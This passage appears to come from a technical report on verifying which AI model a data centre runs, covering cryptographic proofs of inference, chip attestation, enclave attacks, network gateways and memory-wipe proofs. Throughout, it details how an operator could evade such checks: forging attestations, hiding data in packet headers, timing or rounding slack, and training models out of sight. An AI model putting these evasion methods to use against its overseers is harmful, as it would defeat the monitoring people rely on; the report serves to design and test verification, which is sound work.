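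Between zkLLM and FlashProve, several projects improved the methods on small models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved the computations of GPT-2, a model from 2019, without a graphics chip. DeepProve covers a whole generated answer in one proof, which avoids proving the growing text again for every new token. *NANOZK* splits the model into layers and proves each separately, so many machines can share the work. However, noze points out that *NANOZK*'s full measurements stop at blocks that handle 128 numbers per token. The time for blocks of GPT-2's width, 768 numbers, is a projection.

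The startup Attestable says it supports texts of up to 16,000 tokens. As of August 2026 it had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not review that system's security.

### Proving one request in 10,000

Proving every answer would take many times more chips than serving them. If the example cluster answers 1.25 billion requests a day, as assumed for replay, it would also use up the 16 million requests FlashProve allows per commitment in about 18 minutes, and making a commitment to Maverick takes 39 minutes.

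An operator can instead prove a random sample. If it proves one request in 10,000 at 72 times the ordinary cost, the extra GPU time is

72 ÷ 10,000 = 0.72 percent

If proving an answer takes 94 times as much computation as producing it, proving a 0.01 percent sample of answers adds 0.94 percent to the total computation. Replaying the same sample would add about 0.01 percent if each replay took as much computation as the original, but someone would have to trust the replay machines.

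For the example cluster, the sample is 125,000 proofs a day. Checking them would occupy about 30 processor threads, and the proof files would total 2.3 terabytes. The commitment would last four months. At 1,024 tokens per request and 18 proved tokens a second per H100, the operator would need about 80 H100s, or less than 0.1 percent of a cluster of that size. This share is below 0.72 percent because the example chips are much less busy under the assumed traffic than the chips in FlashProve's baseline.

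If a server gave 100,000 false answers a day, the sample would include about ten of them. By the earlier detection formula, proofs covering each whole answer would almost certainly catch the operator. A proof of a single token is much weaker evidence. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 4-bit copies of a model chose the same token as the original about 92 percent of the time. If that rate applied here, a one-token check would expose such a copy in only 8 percent of sampled answers, and ten checks would catch it 57 percent of the time.

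### Long contexts

The 0.7 percent estimate holds only for short requests, because FlashProve can't prove a request longer than 1,024 tokens. A verifier who could sample only short requests would learn nothing about longer ones, so the operator could send every long document or programming task to another model.

Proofs can cover longer texts, but they take more time per token. Because attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the attention work. Solberg measured the effect on a 32-billion-weight model by proving 16,384 tokens in two ways. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, while one text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. These timings imply that attention accounted for about 48 seconds in the first case and 193 in the second. By the same calculation, a single text of 131,072 tokens, eight times as long as the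 16,384-token text, would take about 35 times as long to prove, or nearly four hours.

Ordinary inference also slows down with length, so the overhead rises only if attention has a higher proving overhead than the rest of the model. The softmax lookups could cause this. Suppose half of a cluster's GPU time went to long requests and their overhead was 300 times instead of 72. Proving one request in 10,000 would then add about 1.9 percent, which an operator could probably still accept. The larger obstacle is that the published proof systems haven't been demonstrated at the lengths current models accept. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, accepts 256,000 tokens, sixteen times Attestable's limit.

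Song suggests sampling within each answer as well. The operator would commit to its intermediate values and prove only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. With the default 315 samples, the method tolerates an operator that gets just under half of the computation wrong. Lowering that limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song's tests of full proofs used much smaller models than Maverick, including one with 0.6 billion weights whose proof took 450 seconds.

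### The arithmetic that the operator serves

A proof of the whole-number model is weak evidence about an answer that the operator produced with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version of Maverick has a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. Some of that gap probably comes from FlashProve's 4-bit weights. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 differs at 13.7 percent of positions. But Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard sets of exam questions, so whole-number arithmetic can preserve most of a model's ability.

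The operator could serve the whole-number model itself, so the proof would cover exactly what users receive. But it would have to give up its usual software and accept a slightly different model. If it kept the ordinary model, the verifier would have to allow for differences that arise even when the operator is honest. An allowance large enough for a gap of 7 to 9 percent might also admit a 4-bit copy of M, since the 4-bit copies that Karvonen and colleagues tested differed from the originals by about as much.

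Song's alternative leaves the ordinary software in place. It compares each sampled operation with a reference calculation on the same recorded inputs and accepts a difference only if rounding in that one operation could explain it. Errors therefore can't build up from layer to layer. In calibration tests on five models, the method falsely rejected none of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of honest computation.

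A failed proof can also leak information. If honest rounding sometimes makes a proof impossible, the failure depends on the model's hidden internal values, so someone who sends enough prompts could learn about those values from the pattern of failures. Song therefore sets a target of at most one honest failure in about a million answers. At 125,000 proofs a day, that would still allow about one failure every eight days, so an agreement would need a procedure for handling them.

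### Errors in the proof system

A proof system can accept a false statement if its designers leave out a condition. Suppose a system works with remainders after division by 101 and has to prove that 33, divided by 10 and rounded down, is 3. It might check that 33 = 10 × 3 + 3. But 10 × 13 + 4 = 134, which also leaves a remainder of 33 after division by 101. Unless the system limits the size of the answer, the operator can claim that the answer is 13 and still pass.

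Lookups can fail in a similar way, because a common method counts them using the same remainders. If the prime is 101, an operator that used a forbidden pair exactly 101 times would have a count of zero. Real primes are much larger, but a real computation can still need more lookups than its prime. The number of lookups in Solberg's largest run was over 300 times its prime, which is why Sable counts lookups in smaller groups.

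Anthropic's team guarded against such mistakes with Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs establish that honest proofs pass, that false statements fail except with negligible probability, and that a proof doesn't reveal the weights. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and Constantin reports that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit.

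Those guarantees apply to the protocol as written in Lean. Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three forms (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team doesn't promise they match. Someone has to check by hand that the Lean statements match the intended claims. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. A treaty inspectorate could run the slow verifier on any important result.

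The proving program has no formal checks of its own. This is a bigger problem for the operator than for the verifier. A sound verifier rejects a false proof whatever program produced it, but a faulty proving program could put information about M's weights into the proof file. The operator would want to audit the program closely before proving anything about a closed model. Sable doesn't hide the weights at all, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model.

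### Answers without proofs

If the operator chooses which answers to prove, it can use M for those and a cheaper model for the rest. As with replay, the verifier must choose the sample after the operator commits to its answers, and must treat a missing proof as a failure that the operator has to explain. Neither replay nor proof covers work that the operator never lists.

A valid proof doesn't show where the computation took place. According to Song, the proof establishes that the prover has a correct record of the computation, whichever GPU produced it. To tie the answer to particular hardware, the verifier needs evidence from the chips.

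## Attestation by the chips themselves

The cluster's own chips can supply that evidence through attestation, which means signing reports about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says these reports cover the chips' identity, configuration and operating state. Signing a report takes a fraction of a second, so attestation takes far less computing time than a cryptographic proof. But unlike a proof, which relies on mathematics, an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it.

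### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. During manufacture, each chip gets a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the server starts, a small piece of built-in code runs first. Engineers call it the root of trust, because everything later depends on it and nothing checks it. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes the chain that follows. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) to the operating system and the inference program. To measure a component is to hash it. The chip keeps the result in a register that software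 can add to but can't overwrite:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

where H is a hash function. If a server loads firmware F, operating system O and inference program P, the register's final value depends on all three and on their order. Software that loads later can't remove an earlier entry. An altered O could add more entries, but it would have to break the hash function to bring the register back to the value that the approved software gives.

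To get a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. Without the random number, the operator could resend an old report from when the server ran the right software. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the register's value with the one it calculated from the approved F, O and P.

Ruiloba Portilla contrasts attestation with secure boot, in which a chip refuses to start firmware that the maker hasn't signed. Secure boot needs only the maker's public key, whereas attestation needs a secret inside every chip, and anyone who extracts it can forge that chip's reports.

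### Where the weights enter the chain

The report described so far would look the same whichever model the server had loaded, because the inference program reads the weights from a disk after it has started, and the start-up chain measures programs, not the data they read later. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* distinguishes two existing technologies. Platform attestation shows that a chip is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing also shows what code is running in a protected area of the chip. Neither identifies M unless that code measures the weights.

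The inference program therefore has to copy the weights into protected memory, hash them there and add the hash to the report, so the verifier can compare it with the operator's commitment. Hashing the file on disk isn't enough, because the operator could swap the file after it was hashed but before the program loaded it. The program also mustn't accept new weights or an adapter later without reporting the change.

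The program can tie its answers to the report by creating a fresh pair of keys in protected memory and including the public key in the report. It then uses the private key to sign a hash of each prompt and answer. One report covers every answer until the server restarts.

| What the report covers | What the verifier learns | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | The chip is genuine and up to date | Run any program and any model |
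| Also the inference program | The approved program started | Load any weights |
| Also the weights in protected memory | The program loaded M | Send users' requests to another server |
| Also a key for signing answers | A signed answer came from M | Run other models on chips that send no reports |

This assumes that the verifier knows what the inference program does. A program could load a model that is cheaper to run but put M's hash in the report, and the chip would still sign it. The operator can publish the source code so that the verifier can compile it and check that the compiled program's hash matches the one in the report. If the code is too valuable to publish, the verifier could read it in a facility that both sides trust.

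The example cluster would produce 100,000 chip reports. Even at ten kilobytes each, they would total only a gigabyte, so the verifier could collect a full set every hour. The verifier would still need a separate count of the chips, because it learns nothing about a chip that sends no report.

A valid report also doesn't show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection. A client could therefore check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a compromised one. The flaw affects services including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

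The example operator could forward the verifier's challenge to another building, just as it could forward test prompts. Signed answers would still show which model produced them, but the verifier would need other methods to locate the chip.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It relies on enclaves (trusted execution environments), which chipmakers first built into ordinary server processors. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia brought the technology to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and planned to include it in the next generation, Blackwell.

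Attestation on an AI server depends on both the AI chip and the server's Intel or AMD processor. The Intel or AMD processor runs a protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside the real one), which checks the AI chip's report and sends the chip the model in encrypted form. If the virtual machine's protection fails, the AI chip's report becomes much less useful.

Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis, calls it proprietary and highly complex. Some of its components exist only inside the chip or as compiled programs without source code. Data can travel between the two processors by several paths, each with its own format and mechanism, which gives an attacker more places to look for a mistake.

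*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification workshop by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that confidential computing can already prove that the expected model has been loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code. It adds that current versions typically don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. M is smaller but still spans five chips, so the protection has to cover all five and the links between them. Jin and colleagues describe enclave support on AI chips as inconsistent, which is why AFTUNE runs its checks on ordinary processors.

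On a single chip, the loss of speed seems small. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, benchmarked Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024 and measured a loss of less than 7 percent for typical requests and almost none for long requests to large models. Most of the loss came from encrypting data entering and leaving the chip. At 7 percent, the example operator would need about 7,500 extra chips to keep the same output. But the benchmark didn't cover a model spread over several chips, so the figure for M could be higher.

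Companies mostly use the technology to protect users' privacy. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models in protected areas on Google's own chips, and a user's device checks the server's attestation before sending it data. Meta's Private Processing has a similar purpose. Users of these services want to know that the company can't read their messages, and an attestation report can help establish that without identifying the model's weights.

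A design that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025 protects the model as well as the user. The weights stay encrypted, and the server gets the key only after its enclave has attested to the approved software, so stolen weights are useless without the key. This prevents M from running under unapproved software, but it doesn't prove to a verifier that the approved software is running only M. For that, the operator would still have to include the hash of the weights in the report.

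### Cheap attacks by people with access to the server

Attestation fails if someone can extract a chip's key or change what the chip measures. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers did both with cheap, home-made hardware.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed an attack called Battering RAM in September 2025. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech followed in October with TEE.fail, which also worked on newer servers. In September 2026, a group from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first of these attacks to alter protected data on an up-to-date Intel system rather than only read it.

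| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Protection it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief physical access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's GPU attestation |
| DDRop | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

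TEE.fail matters most for AI chips. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, it exposed the keys that sign attestations. Because Nvidia's scheme relies on the Intel or AMD processor, an attacker could run AI work without protection while presenting reports that it was protected. DDRop achieved a similar result by letting researchers overwrite the start-up measurement, so that an attacker's virtual machine passed as a trusted one.

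Intel and AMD replied that their products' security guarantees do not cover attacks requiring physical access. AMD said in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fix for one such attack. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it called another physical attack out of scope but released updates anyway in December 2025. A complete fix may require new hardware. KU Leuven attributes the Battering RAM attack to the chips' architecture and doubts that anyone can easily fix it.

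The vendors' position makes sense for much of the cloud business. A reseller that rents servers from a large cloud company controls the software but can't open the machines, so its customers can still get useful evidence from attestation. But in the example data centre, the operator owns the building, employs the technicians and controls every operating system, so it has all the access the attacks require and no time limit.

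*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Suppose the operator wants to train an undeclared model on 500 of its servers and needs a separate key from each to forge their reports. At three minutes a server, the work would take 25 hours. If every server needed its own $1,000 device, the equipment would cost $500,000, a tiny fraction of the price of 4,000 AI chips. The account of the AViD workshop similarly concludes that attestations from the hardware inside a data centre are probably insufficient on their own against a state that controls it.

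Attackers can exploit some flaws without opening the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let an attacker forge attestations using software alone. Chip makers promise to resist attacks of this kind. A verifier should therefore reject reports from chips without the latest updates, and should treat older reports with suspicion whenever someone finds a new flaw.

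### Why rival states can't easily share a root of trust

Even if nobody tampers with the servers, the verifier has to trust the chips' maker, which decides which keys count as genuine and which firmware the chips accept. According to the same survey, the protocol can't prevent a maker and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations. They might not be able to read existing enclaves, but they could add a fake one to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing.

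Suppose the United States wants to check a cluster in China. If the cluster uses Huawei's chips, the United States has to trust reports signed with keys from a Chinese company. With Nvidia's chips, China has to worry about a hidden function that leaks secrets or shuts the chips down. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification by AI chips.

Each state could install its own key in every chip, and each report could require signatures from both keys. Neither state could then forge reports by issuing fake keys. But both keys would sign measurements from the same circuits, so a hidden flaw that made those circuits misreport the weights would produce a false report with two valid signatures.

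Finding such a flaw is hard because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors and passes through many companies. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues pick out several of these threats. An outside supplier can hide a malicious circuit in a block of the design. A factory can alter the chemical treatment of some transistors without necessarily changing the layout that a scan shows. Someone can swap one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Nobody can patch these flaws after installation, so Cankaya and colleagues prefer a monitoring design that needs no jointly trusted chip.

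### Sealed enclosures

A sealed enclosure around each server would make the physical attacks harder to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than complete tamper resistance. A state with enough money can probably open any enclosure, but it may not be able to reseal it without leaving a mark.

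If the operator opened 500 of the 12,500 servers, an inspector who examined 74 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one opened server, provided that tampering always left a visible mark. The inspector would need access to the site, however. Honest technicians also have to open servers to replace broken parts, so an agreement would need a procedure for resealing them.

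Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem. Sealing a server also does not fix a flaw already present in the chip.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts a "guarantee processor" in the enclosure with the AI chip. This processor can encrypt and authenticate the data that leaves the chip and sign statements about the chip's work. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the signing keys and other secrets. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit works on its own so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

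The guarantee processor could identify M by hashing the weights as they entered the AI chip and comparing the result with the operator's commitment. It could then sign a certificate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the owner could choose whether to show this certificate to others. The AI chip would no longer need to measure anything. Both states would have to trust the smaller guarantee processor, which they could design for the purpose. The paper recommends publishing the processor's design so that anyone could analyse it and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

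An open design can still contain mistakes. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes how AI agents searched for flaws in root-of-trust designs, including Caliptra, one of the open designs that FlexHEG's proponents recommend. In Caliptra they found a flaw that let ordinary users of the chip issue commands reserved for privileged ones. *Mjolnir* warns that some root-of-trust flaws can never be patched. Unlike a closed design, though, a published one still lets both sides look for such mistakes before a factory makes the chips.

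Ansari also points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. All of the AI chip's traffic passes through the processor, which might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a figure for how much. The example server moves a terabyte of weights into its chips when it starts, and the chips that hold M exchange data for every token of every answer. If the guarantee processor couldn't keep up, expensive chips would sit idle.

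FlexHEG is some way from use. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation, the group of proposals that includes FlexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature. On that estimate, a project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Much of the second period is the time new chips take to replace old ones, which faster engineering wouldn't shorten.

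### Jointly inspected manufacture

To trust a guarantee processor, or an AI chip with attestation built in, both states need to know that the factory made what the design specifies. Scher and Thiergart propose international inspectors who review the designs, visit the factories and test a few randomly chosen chips. They rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of factories as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. Inspectors can use existing methods to count wafers and interview staff.

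Comparing a finished chip with its design is harder. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide whether a scan of the chip's layout matches the code that describes its circuits. Someone also has to review the code, because a chip with a flaw that a designer put there would still match its design. If a factory altered only a few chips, a small random sample could miss them all.

Since every technique misses something, Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several and applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips. They also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets. National standards could supply some of the procedures. According to Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, the US National Security Agency released two reports on deliberate threats to custom chips in August 2026, including the first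 of three planned reports on levels of assurance. A rival government wouldn't accept the agency's assurance about a chip, but the rival's inspectors could run the same tests.

Inspection can start with new chips, but the 100,000 chips in the example cluster have already left the factory. Baker and colleagues accept that operators may have to replace AI chips that aren't secure enough. They think external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, because some versions could be fitted around chips already in a data centre.

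## Accounting for all other work in the cluster

Unlike replay and proofs, devices on the cables around the chips can cover work that the operator has never reported. The 500 servers in the example that are training an undeclared successor model have answered no customers and appear in no log, so even a million matching replays would give no evidence about them.

A successor model has to be moved out of the building before anyone else can use it, and checks on the external cables can detect that transfer. Training the model also takes chips, memory and network capacity, and limits on these inside the building can make the project too slow to be worthwhile.

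### A gateway on every outside link

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or hashes all the data passing through. Cankaya and colleagues build the tap into a "Secure Gateway Device", and every link between the cluster and the outside world passes through one. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles prompts and answers in readable form.

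An operator could hide results in network traffic even if the traffic is hashed. Data travels in packets, each with a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header that helps deliver it. Some header fields, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data, can hold almost any value. The operator could write hidden results into these fields a few bits at a time, and replaying M would not show that the values were wrong. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers, fills unused space with zeros, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection.

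Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them jointly. The operator's device and the verifier's device each pick a number and commit to it cryptographically. Then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk to avoid delaying the traffic.

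Timing can also carry a message, with a long gap between packets for 1 and a short gap for 0. The gateway removes this signal by holding packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releasing them on a fixed schedule. The order of the packets could carry much more information, because the operator controls every connection at once. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose sending a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order.

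The verifier's hash processor could send out more than hashes, so the operator needs to check its output. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, and the operator recomputes the hashes to check them. The operator also runs a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't altered them. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because both rely on the splitters, which contain no processor and run no software.

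### One request, from the tap to the challenge

When a customer's encrypted request reaches the example data centre, a front-end server decrypts it. The gateway cleans the headers and hashes the payload, and the internal network carries the request to one of the 12,500 servers. M's answer takes the same route in reverse. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

The agreement fixes how many packets go into one hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet, in which two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other. The next hash begins at token 31 of the second answer. The operator keeps an index of the prompts and parts of answers that each hash covers.

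Months later, the verifier picks that 150-packet hash at random. The operator finds the matching record and sends both prompts and both answers to the secure replay cluster, which runs M on the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If another model produced the answers and the operator recorded them accurately, M's answers won't match the record. If the operator replaced them with answers that M would have given, the replay will match the record, but the new hash won't match the one the verifier picked. The operator therefore can't falsify its log later without being caught, as it could if the verifier had only the log.

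The number of packets per hash is a compromise, because hashing every packet separately forces the verifier to store an enormous number of hashes, while hashing a month of packets together means recomputing a month of work for a single challenge. Very short records also endanger customers' privacy. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and recover the token by finding the matching hash. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

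Storage is affordable. At full load, 100,000 chips might generate 200 million tokens a second, and the usual format for streaming answers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of text. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data centre. The true cost should be much lower, because the operator could compress the records, or leave out the wrappers and rebuild them when needed.

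### What the gateway leaves open

Physical monitoring has to rule out radio signals and patterns in the power supply as well as hidden cables. Cankaya and colleagues leave that monitoring and the replay to other work. They also don't restrict hidden messages in incoming prompts, which customers can word however they like.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers, and exact replay would close it. If the replay instead tolerates rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. At full load, the example cluster could leak 20 megabits a second this way, enough to send out M's terabyte in less than five days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days, but they assumed far less traffic.

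Other leaks are tiny by comparison. For example, an operator could cut off an answer at a chosen token and blame a hardware fault. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of stopping point carries about 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips should have about 96 genuine faults a day, so an operator that reported no more faults than that could send about a kilobit a day. That is too little to steal weights but enough to report whether a secret experiment worked.

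Nobody has yet built the gateway in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Existing devices clean headers at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Even a perfect gateway would not prove that only M ran, because the operator could train the successor inside the building and keep it there. To find it, the verifier has to look at the cluster's capacity or the traffic between its racks.

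### Comparing declared work with capacity

Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful challenges make hidden work unlikely, because the declared work would have left no time for it. This argument holds only if the cluster is busy. The example cluster answers 1.25 billion requests a day. At 1,024 tokens each, that is about 15 million tokens a second, or 7 percent of the 200 million the chips might manage. The maximum would be lower for a model as large as M, but the operator could still have most of its chips free.

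Full servers have spare capacity too. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The operator could fill the rest with dummy calculations that the verifier can check, but these would use electricity and might slow down the real work.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company record all its chip-hours in a database, by type of work, type of chip and model, for auditors to check. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even when companies try hard to cheat. In the example cluster, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, more than the 4,000 that are training the successor. The method could therefore show roughly how a company divides its computing between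 research and customers, but not that only M ran.

That margin matters because a cheater will put the forbidden work wherever monitoring is weakest. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes this point about nearly every proposed restriction on AI research, including rules that don't mention computing power. For instance, a company that has promised to delay using a new model internally could run it on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

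How small the margin has to be depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds for slowing training substantially with today's algorithms and considers any one of them sufficient:

- accounting for more than 95 percent of the cluster's computation or memory;
- wiping its memory every few minutes;
- recomputing outputs so accurately that hidden data makes up less than 0.01 percent of the traffic.

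An error of 6 percent is slightly too large to meet the accounting threshold. The statistical replay check described earlier limits hidden data to 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the last threshold. In a later edit, the author was more hopeful and expected prototypes of some of these measures within months.

### Limiting bandwidth between racks

The verifier can also try to make hidden training impractical rather than detect it. A large training run spreads its work over many racks. After each step, the racks have to combine their results by exchanging a gradient, a list with one number for each weight that specifies how to adjust it. For a model of M's size, the gradient is about a terabyte at 8-bit precision. Racks that only serve customers exchange little more than text.

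Data centres usually have a fast "back-end" network between the racks for such exchanges and a separate "front-end" network for prompts and answers. An agreement could require the operator to remove the back-end network and limit each rack's front-end connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second. Sending a terabyte would then take

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or nearly 28 hours. An ordinary 400-gigabit link needs 20 seconds. Removing the back-end network alone would achieve little, because the operator could send gradients over the front end.

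Customers' text should fit within the limit. Suppose each example rack holds eight servers, or 64 chips, and generates 128,000 tokens a second at full load. If every token had its own 200-byte wrapper, the rack would send 26 megabytes a second, which is too much. With ten tokens in each wrapper, it would send about 3 megabytes a second. Video needs far more bandwidth, and AI agents that watch a computer screen might too, so an agreement would need a separate arrangement for them. The operator would also have to keep each conversation's cache of intermediate results within one rack, or get permission to connect a few racks at high speed.

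Some operators already have their own reasons to limit bandwidth. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing traffic, which make model weights harder to steal. Equipment designed for either security or verification could help with the other.

The limit would slow low-communication training much less than some other kinds. In low-communication training, each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the racks then exchange compressed summaries of the changes. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with a method of this kind called SparseLoCo. Its training run exchanged summaries every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers.

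For a trillion weights, the same settings reduce 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which take 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. If each step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take five minutes. Each cycle then lasts about 51 minutes instead of five, so training slows roughly tenfold. A hidden run that would have taken a month would still finish, though it would take most of a year.

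The evidence for this estimate is thin. Covenant-72B had 20 copies training side by side, whereas the example cluster has about 1,560 racks, and nobody trained a matching model over a fast network to measure the effect of the compression. SparseLoCo did as well as ordinary training in its controlled comparison, but that used only 16 copies of a model with 2 billion weights. At frontier scale the method might work badly and slow training far more than tenfold. It might also improve, and if the racks could take 300 steps between exchanges without the model learning less, the slowdown would fall to about twofold.

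Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. Making the attempts is inference, and it often accounts for most of the computing. An operator could use the monitored racks to make attempts and a small hidden site to adjust the weights. It would have to smuggle the best attempts out past the taps and bring updated weights back in. At 10 megabytes a second, a 3-gigabyte update would reach a rack in five minutes, which helps explain why the threshold for memory wipes is so short.

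A single rack can also run any model that fits in it while exchanging only text, so bandwidth limits give no evidence about which model answers a customer.

### Wiping memory and proving it

A slow connection still lets a rack build up a hidden model over weeks. The verifier can prevent this by having the operator periodically erase the rack's memory and reload M from a store of approved files, each of which matches a commitment. The link to that store wouldn't need a speed limit, because only approved files could come through it.

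The operator has to prove that it erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends a short random seed, and the server uses it to calculate enough numbers, called labels, to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the labels at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. A server that kept part of a hidden model in one of those locations would not have the label.

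It could try to recalculate the label, so the method makes that slow. Each label depends on several earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

where H is again a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are earlier positions. To recover a discarded label, the server has to recompute a long series of others. Amodo Design assumed that a reply takes at most a millisecond, in which its test processor could compute 40,900 hashes. It therefore used labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recover.

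A few random requests are enough to find a large hidden file. If a server with 1,600 gigabytes of chip memory held a hidden 100-gigabyte model, 100 requests would have a 99.8 percent chance of hitting it at least once. Finding one hidden gigabyte with 95 percent probability would take about 4,800 requests.

Calculating the labels is most of the work, because many of them are too easy to recover and serve only as steps towards harder ones. In Amodo Design's initial calculation, filling 130 gibibytes of ordinary memory took 61 hours and required 2,084 times as many labels as the memory could hold. Dividing the memory into small sections and calculating the labels for each separately made the process much faster. Amodo Design estimates that filling one server in Nvidia's GB200 series takes 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them.

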